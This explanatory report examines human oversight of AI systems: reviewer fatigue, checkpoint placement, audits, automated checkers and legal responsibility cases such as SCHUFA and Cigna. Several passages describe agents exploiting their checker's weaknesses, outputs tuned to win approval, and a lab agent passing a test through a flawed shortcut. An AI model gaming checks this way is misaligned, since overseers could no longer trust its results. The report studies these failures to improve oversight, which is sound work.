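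The evidence that people lose skill by using AI is much weaker than the evidence that wrong advice misleads them. The Polish result is a good reason to test people regularly without their tools, but not to assume that everyone who uses AI is losing skill.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that reliable oversight needs attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work, and that long use of AI weakens all three.

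Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions accordingly. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the training will favour agents that write that way, and their work will be harder to check. Each part of this loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it.

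Their slogan goes further than the evidence on skill. Studies such as the Polish one concern people who use AI for part of their own job, not people who supervise an agent all day. The claim is better supported for attention, since Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But the 36 programmers did improve after they learned what they had missed. Whether people adapt may therefore depend largely on getting that feedback, which is usually missing when errors are silent.

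Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but they don't share the view that these will solve the problem. A tired person may not read them, and no screen design can shorten a shift or give a reviewer knowledge she lacks. The experiments with clearer traces partly support this argument, because reviewers became more confident without clearly catching more errors.

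Mitchell and colleagues give three replies to the view that AI will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary: nobody has shown this yet, laws require oversight now, and agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. In Anthropic's experiment, however, software was already far better than the testers at blocking dangerous commands, which weakens the case for asking people to approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues can accept this result, since they recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgment. But a filter for destructive commands couldn't help the claims office determine whether 03/05 means 3 May or 5 March.

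### What an employer can do

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings. The examples here apply them to the claims office.

| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The clerk writes down her own reading of a date before she sees the software's |
| Decision design | The clerk reviews related changes together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment |
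| Behavioural monitoring | The office notices when her reviews get shorter but she still approves as much |
| Training and exercises | Clerks regularly process some claims without the software |
| Workload and scheduling | Clerks take fixed breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The office doesn't reward clerks for the number of claims they approve |

They recommend combining several of these remedies and note that some, such as breaks and rotation, work even when the clerk doesn't realise that her judgment is slipping. They have not tested the combination. Some remedies also slow the work, since every claim a clerk processes by hand for practice takes longer.

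The results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an office monitoring its reviewers shouldn't rely on how confident they feel. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught a silent error and 3.5 when they missed one. These ratings worked best when compared with the same person's usual rating. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of that difference is time spent fixing the error.

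A more direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the clerk catches. Suppose the office adds three a day to the 100 items she checks. After 20 working days she has seen 60 planted errors, and if she caught 45, her detection rate is 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Planting errors also makes mistakes less rare and, if the office tells her which ones she missed, gives her feedback she doesn't get from errors that nobody notices.

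An office that plants errors in claims to test a clerk has to remove any she misses before it pays the claim. The errors also have to be realistic, because a clerk who catches an absurd date may still miss a plausible one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. A clerk who fears this may learn to hunt for planted errors instead of checking the claims.

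## Choosing which steps a person should check

The claims office's software makes 8,000 sub-decisions a day. A clerk who checked one a minute for eight hours would get through 480 of them, and would probably be checking poorly by the end. The office therefore has to choose the checks that do the most good, which means estimating how much each one would help.

### What a check is worth

The value of checking a step is

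(chance of error) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss avoided) − (cost of review).

This formula applies when a person checks the software's result and can correct it, unlike the deferral rule for uncertain cases, which applies when a person takes over the decision.

The last two steps in the claims office calculate the payment and draft the decision letter. Suppose a wrong calculation leads to an overpayment the office can't get back, at an average loss of €500. The office can fix a mistake in a letter by sending a corrected one for €20.

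| | Payment | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 2% |
| Chance the clerk catches it | 75% | 75% |
| Loss avoided | €500 | €20 |
| Expected benefit | €7.50 | €0.30 |
| Cost of a one-minute check | €1 | €1 |
| Value of the check | €6.50 | −€0.70 |

The clerk should check the payments but not the letters. With these error and catch rates, a check pays for itself only when it could prevent a loss of more than about €67, so the office could also skip checks on very small payments.

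A reversible mistake can still be expensive. If one faulty letter in ten made a customer miss the deadline to appeal and lose €500, the average loss per faulty letter would rise to €68, and checking letters would just about break even.

The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. If the clerk caught only 14% of wrong payments, which is how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the value of a payment check would drop from €6.50 to €0.40. Giving her better evidence might then be worth more than giving her more payments to check.

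The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by "correcting" results that were right. If the clerk wrongly changed 1% of the correct payments, and the average loss per error was the same, these mistakes would cost €4.90 per check and cancel most of the benefit.

### What factories know about inspection

Factories have faced a similar problem for decades, because a part may pass through many machines before sale. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes two extreme strategies. One is to inspect after every stage, which finds defects early but may cost more than it saves. The other is to inspect only the finished product, which is cheaper unless a fault from the first stage forces the factory to repeat all the work. The cheapest plan balances the cost of inspecting against the cost of repairing or scrapping parts.

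Many models in this field assume that inspectors never make mistakes, which Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call unrealistic. When inspectors can be wrong, a single cut-off for when to inspect is usually, but not always, best, according to *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*.

Managers also use rules of thumb, such as inspecting before an expensive operation or before one that would hide a defect. Peters and Williams noted in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (1984) that such rules were intuitively appealing but nobody had tested them individually.

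An office doesn't need perfect figures to choose its checks better than it would by habit. *Inspection for circuit board assembly* calculated when a factory should test its boards and which ones it should reject. The researchers couldn't get all the data their model needed and had to apply it piecemeal, but their policy was still significantly better than the factory's old one. An office that uses AI has to update its figures more often than a factory does, because a new version of the software can suddenly change the error rates.

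### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint can go in four main places, and each suits a different kind of mistake.

| Checkpoint | What it can catch in the claims office | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan starts | A missing step, such as asking whether someone else has already paid | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Where later steps depend on one result | A misread date, before the software uses it to check coverage, weather and earlier claims | Mistakes in the later steps |
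| Before an irreversible action | An overpayment, while the office still has the money | Harm that earlier steps have already done |
| At the end | A wrong result, whichever step caused it | The cause, and any chance to prevent what can't be undone |

The claims office needs to review its fixed list of steps only once, but an agent that makes a new plan for each job needs its steps reviewed more often.

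Checking dates early in the chain also keeps a misread date from leading to a confidently worded finding that the final reviewer has little reason to question.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) derives a rule for spacing checks in a related problem, tracing a bad result to the step that caused it. Some evidence is lost at each step, so the longest stretch without a check matters most. If all steps are alike, the best schedule spaces the checks evenly. With eight steps and two checks, the checks come after the fourth and eighth steps. If some steps lose more information than others, for instance by summarising a long document, the stretches that contain them should be shorter. The rule helps find faults, but it doesn't account for differences in what the steps do, such as moving money or drafting a letter.

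*When Should Users Check?* places checks to save the user time. In the paper's early study with eight people, most users handled an agent's mistakes by looking at the final result, going back through the steps to find the first error, telling the agent how to fix it, and waiting while it redid the rest. Checking more often takes time, but it leaves fewer steps to search and redo when something goes wrong. The paper's model compares the time spent checking and correcting errors for every possible set of checkpoints and picks the fastest set.

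In one example, an agent's five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. The model places checks after the second, third and fifth steps, so the last two steps run without a check between them.

The researchers tested the method with 48 people on three simulated tasks: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. However, the model assumes that people always recognise an error at a checkpoint, and it counts only time. It would not put a check before a payment just because the money can't be recovered, so an office would have to add that check itself.

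Many automated workflows seem to have no such check. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting software services, and found that a model's output usually goes straight to an action without an explicit human step. In one exception, a workflow for paying invoices looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with a database. If a case is ambiguous, it messages a person and waits for a decision. The study examined the workflow files, which can't show what happens in use. For example, a company might approve its payments in a separate banking system.

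### Random audits

Because checkpoints leave most steps unwatched, the office needs a way to find out if one of those steps starts to fail. It can check a random sample of each step's results.

If a step has an error rate of e, the chance that a sample of n results contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one error, the office has to make that chance 5% or less, so it needs

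n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

| Error rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only 75% of them, she needs 199 samples instead of 149 at a 2% error rate. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how common errors are. One error in 299 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from close to zero to nearly 2%.

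The claims office could audit 149 results from each of its eight steps every week. These 1,192 checks would take about four hours a day, compared with 133 hours a day for checking everything. If an update raised one step's error rate from 2% to 10%, the auditor would see about three errors a day from that step instead of three a week, and would soon notice the change.

However, an audit does very little for an individual customer. A step with a 2% error rate makes about 100 mistakes in the 5,000 claims processed over five days. The audit finds about three of them and misses the other 97. Even those three customers benefit only if the office audits their claims before acting on them or can still correct the mistakes. An audit is mainly useful for showing the office when a step needs repair or a checkpoint.

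The sample also has to be random. An office that audits only the cases the software marked as uncertain will never see the mistakes in the other cases. A random sample can still contain too few cases of a rare kind. Only about 15 of the 149 documents would be handwritten, so an office worried about handwriting should draw a separate sample of handwritten documents.

Offices can also check whether reviewers understand the work they oversee. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the software used and where somebody could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this with plenty of time probably can't do it during a busy day.

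### Planning for a tired reviewer

The value formula treats each check separately, but each check leaves the clerk a little more tired for the next. Suppose checking one more letter lowers her catch rate by half a percentage point on each of the next 100 payments. That check would then cost the office an average of €5 in missed mistakes, five times the €1 it thought it was spending.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that takes this into account when it decides which cases to send to a person. Ordinary learning to defer assumes that the person is equally reliable all day. FALCON keeps count of how many cases she has already handled. Its model has her accuracy rise briefly as she warms up, then fall along an S-shaped curve. After n cases, the falling part of the curve is

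accuracy = low + (peak − low) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

where k sets how steep the fall is, m is its midpoint, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For someone who falls from a peak of 95% toward a low of 65%, with k at 0.1 and a midpoint of 40 cases, accuracy is about 91% after 20 cases, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60. She recovers overnight but not during the session.

FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many right answers as possible over a whole session, while keeping the share of cases it sends to the person within a set range. It may therefore handle a moderately hard case itself early on so that the person is fresher for a harder one later.

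Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, including microscope slides of colon tissue. They scored each method by its average accuracy over all possible ways of dividing the work between person and software. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On a set of everyday images, they also trained and tested each method separately for each of three kinds of reviewer.

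| Reviewer | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Allowing for fatigue mattered much more when the reviewer tired quickly. But all the reviewers were simulated, and they tired according to the same kind of curve that FALCON had trained on. A further test took its fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, though the reviewers in that test were also simulated. The model also treats every case as equally tiring, although checking a suspicion of fraud surely tires a clerk more than checking a clear date.

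A later method doesn't need to assume a particular curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained software on the pattern of a person's accuracy over time and then gave it feedback on that person's recent answers. They used the records of three people who had labelled simple photographs. When the researchers replayed these people's answers, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time, though the smallest gain may be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern, and the recent feedback mattered more when a person departed from it.

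The feedback covers only cases that the software sends to the person and that somebody later verifies. If the software stops sending her cases because she seems tired, it may never collect evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that software that takes over whenever a person seems unreliable reduces oversight of its own mistakes.

### When more review makes things worse

Asking for more review could make an office less safe if it tires people enough. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrated this with a simulation of 125 actions by coding agents. Software scored each action for risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the catch rate dropped by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

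| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action was worse than sending about two thirds of them. When the reviewer's capacity is 25, their catch rate reaches its minimum after 65 reviews, so almost half of the 125 actions get very little scrutiny if all are sent.

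Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows largely from that assumption. Language models playing three kinds of reviewer produced the study's reviewer labels, and Turan decided which actions counted as dangerous.

The two-thirds figure doesn't apply to other work. By the author's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, which is also about two thirds. In the claims office, where each step is wrong only 2% of the time, the best share to review would probably be far smaller. A limit still makes sense in other work because checking a harmless action can use up attention needed later for a dangerous one.

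Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and watching for signs of overload, such as long queues or very short reviews. They say the office should slow the software down, pause less important jobs or bring in more reviewers when the work exceeds the limit. This approach is much simpler than FALCON, and an office can start using it before it knows anyone's fatigue curve.

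### Should software do most of the checking?

Software can also review steps, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did. If a person approves nearly everything, her approval may give an office a false sense of security, and replacing her review with a better automated check would make the work safer. An automated check can be cheap enough to run on all 8,000 steps. If each check cost one cent and caught 75% of mistakes, even checking a letter would be worth €0.29.

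Reid and colleagues suggest dividing the work by risk. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. People should review actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects, and any for which the software's confidence is low.

The main argument against relying on automated review is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the software it checks. Suppose the first step misreads 20 dates a day. A checker that catches 75% of them leaves five. But if the checker runs on a similar model, misreads ten of those dates in the same way, and catches 75% of the other ten, it leaves 12 or 13. The ten shared mistakes also look more reliable because both systems produced the same date.

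Planted errors may not reveal that an automated checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If an office tests the checker by changing dates at random, the checker may catch nearly all the changes and still miss smudged threes that both systems read as eights. The office should instead test it on real mistakes that people found independently.

Developers can make the problem worse by training an agent to satisfy its checker. Reid and colleagues point out that this encourages the agent to exploit the checker's weaknesses. The checker's approval rate could then rise while the quality of the work stays the same or falls.

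Automated checks can also create more work for people. If a checker wrongly flagged 2% of correct results across the eight steps, clerks would have to review nearly 160 false alarms a day. Making the checker less strict would reduce the false alarms but let more real mistakes through.

I think the case for replacing most routine approvals with an automated checker is strong, especially where a mistake is easy to define, as with a command that deletes files. The case is much weaker where a person can get evidence the software doesn't have. For example, if it's unclear whether a customer meant 3 May or 5 March, a person can look at the receipt or call the customer, but a person who sees only the checker's verdict adds little.

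The claims office could therefore run automated checks on every step, have clerks check the larger payments, and keep the four hours of random audits a day. The audits should include results that the automated checker approved, because those will include the mistakes it shares with the rest of the software. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people. This would keep the clerks in practice and give the office independent answers to compare with the software's.

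## Who is responsible when a decision is divided into parts

At the end of the eight steps in the invented claims office, a clerk signs a letter refusing to pay a customer for spoiled food, because the software read 03/05 as 3 May and found no storm on that day. The clerk could have paid the claim, so the decision is formally hers. But the software selected the evidence she saw, and she saw only one draft. If the correct date was 5 March, the clerk, her manager and the software's developer can each blame somebody else.

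### When a credit score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a divided decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a private German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

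Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that its score was automated but was not a decision. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because lenders draw strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases.

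The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

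This means that an early step in divided work can count as the decision even if a different organisation takes the last step. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result rests on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. The court set no threshold for how often a low score must lead to refusal. If clerks in the claims office refused 98 of every 100 claims that the fraud step marked as suspicious, the fraud score would look much like SCHUFA's. If they refused 60, it would look more like one piece of evidence among several.

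The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the approval rates for coding agents, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers were using their own judgment. The SCHUFA test avoids this problem because it depends on how far the score determines the outcome, not on whether the score is right.

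### What later rulings and guidance add

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

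The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. The claims office's letter could say that the insurer found no storm on 3 May and would have paid if there had been one. A customer whose food spoiled on 5 March would see the mistake at once.

Regulators have begun to apply the SCHUFA judgment. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from September 2025, in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The regulator found that both companies had made automated decisions, so both were answerable. It barred KSV1870 from scoring this customer for such decisions without consent. It accepted the supplier's automated screening as necessary for the contract, but reprimanded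 the supplier for telling customers too little about it. In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards.

These cases involved no human reviewer. Where someone does review the result, guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS now goes further. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and supervise it accordingly. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

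### Cigna's bulk refusals

The US health insurer Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. When a claim doesn't match the list, software marks it for refusal and a company doctor signs off. The news organisation ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum in 2023, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

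At about 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records. If so, the real decision came earlier, when Cigna put a procedure on the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that costs a few hundred dollars. The company estimated in a presentation that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Whoever approved that change had far more influence on those claims than the doctors who signed the refusal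 letters.

Appeals catch few of the mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but an outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals unappealed.

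Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approves.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Cigna argued that the patients had given no facts to show an illegal scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

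InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may struggle to tell which process was used to refuse them. Van Terheyden, for example, had known nothing about PxDx, and his letter carried a doctor's signature.

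By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and (Proposed) Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the two sides argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial, which is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Disagreeing with a Home Office recommendation

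One Cigna doctor said the company's doctors could refuse 50 claims in about ten seconds. In the UK, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which immigration enforcement case or action an official should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. The tool makes it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. An official who rejects one has to tick boxes and write an explanation, while an official who accepts one only has to click a button and confirm that the case record is up to date.

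Home Office caseworkers must explain their decision when they disagree with the tool's recommendation, but not when they accept it. If each explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who disagrees six times a day spends half an hour on explanations, while one who accepts everything spends none. The Home Office says that a caseworker reviews each recommendation on its merits. It has good reason to record disagreements, because they can show where the tool goes wrong. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances could keep that benefit while reducing the pressure to agree.

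The Home Office has also tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews. Its evaluation, published in 2025, estimated that the tool saved officials 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot.

A summary doesn't recommend an outcome, but it affects what the official takes into account. If an applicant described a threat and the summary leaves it out, the official can discover this only by reading the transcript, which takes the time the tool was meant to save. Linking each statement in the summary to the transcript would help an official check those statements, but not find omissions.

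The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, so in Britain too, an official's click would not be enough to show that a human was meaningfully involved.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of overseers

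The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
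- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Deciding not to use a system takes more than the power to override it. The clerk can override a refusal just by changing the outcome, but to handle the claim without the software she needs the original documents, the skill to assess them and perhaps half an hour. If her office allows her one minute per claim, she cannot do this in practice, even if the rules permit it.

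The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The instructions for use required by Article 13 are meant to inform them of the system's limits. But the rules set no maximum workload for overseers and no minimum share of errors they must catch.

Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist might confirm that the claims office has a stop button and a trained clerk, while an experiment with planted errors would show how many of them she catches.

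Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include most credit-scoring systems and tools that help authorities examine asylum applications, but probably not software that handles claims for spoiled food. Some systems that only prepare material for somebody else's assessment are also exempt, unless they profile people. A developer might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises documents, though a poor summary can change the result. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to treat the credit score as mere preparation.

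The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a law called the AI Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. The same law weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

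### Operators who take the blame

Giving a person formal control can make that person the obvious one to blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such people "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

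One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they had to take over just when they needed that practice.

A similar problem arose in 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to ensure the driver paid attention. Uber had earlier cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible, but she had no say in how Uber designed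 her job, which was mostly to watch a car drive itself.

The EDPS recommends looking for causes beyond the individual. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why she was receiving so many alerts.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests people do badly, such as spotting a tool's errors. The policies may make flawed tools seem acceptable, since officials can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person.

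Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts about how well people catch a tool's errors. It is harder to establish how often an oversight rule leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Dropping the rule would also not improve a poor tool. The AI Act sets requirements on accuracy, data and documentation, and oversight is supposed to deal with the risks that remain. That partly answers Green, provided regulators enforce the other requirements too. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require evidence before deployment that the overseers can do the job, which Green considers essential.

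### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets four conditions that distinguish useful oversight from the kind Green criticises: the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adopts a version of this list in which the third condition is agency, meaning that the person can override the system when appropriate.

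| Condition | What it requires in the claims office | Where it seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The clerk can stop the letter and correct earlier steps | Job centres in Poland |
| Access to the facts | She sees the receipt and both possible dates | Cigna, if its doctors saw no patient records |
| Self-control | She is rested and free to act on her own judgment | Approval of dangerous commands late in long sessions |
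| Fitting intentions | She is trying to get the claim right | Robodebt in Australia |

The EDPS describes examples from Poland and Australia. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted Polish jobseekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and demanded repayments. Many employees issued the notices without proper review, partly because they had targets for how many to issue.

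Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions (power, information and self-control) is morally responsible for the outcome. Blaming someone who lacks any of these is therefore a mistake about who was responsible, as well as unkind. An organisation can act on Elish's concern by checking the conditions before it puts someone in charge.

The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and they don't specify how much power or information is enough. An office still has to measure how many errors its clerk catches. Even a clerk who meets all four conditions may be overseeing a tool that the office should never have bought, so the list doesn't replace the justification that Green wants.

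The EDPS adds that overseers need stable jobs, enough time for each case, training that includes examples of the system failing, and assurance that nobody will punish them for overriding it. Outside auditors should check the overseers' performance as well as the software's. For critical decisions, a second person can judge the case without seeing the first person's answer.

### When overseers follow fair and unfair advice alike

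An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre shows how hard it can be to meet the conditions on information and intentions. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make simulated hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, some received them from a system without that safeguard, and others received none.

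People were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fairness of the results depended partly on which system they used, which supports Green's view that an organisation should fix the tool first. The fair system reduced gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected their choices.

Fairness is also especially hard for an individual overseer to judge, because discrimination often shows up only across many decisions.

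In interviews, participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which better information would not fix. A bank that wants its staff to override unfair recommendations has to tell them to and make sure they don't lose a bonus for doing so. The decisions were simulated, so participants may have taken less care than they would with real applicants, though they also had less to lose by disagreeing with the software.

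### Right answers from the wrong method

Overseers can also accept an answer that is correct but rests on bad work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab that was testing AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test.

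In a made-up example, five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, for an average of 10. An agent that used only the third fly's speed would get the right answer. If the flies in the next experiment moved at 6, 8, 10, 18 and 23, the average would be 13, but the same shortcut would wrongly give 10.

The team discovered the problem only by reconstructing what the agent had done. Such reconstruction can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

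A well-chosen check can be much quicker. In another task, an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first plotted the movement of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But a plot can miss small errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

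This study shows that even experts who know the correct method need records of the work and a reason to open them. It covers only one lab, where experts had time to investigate, and it doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

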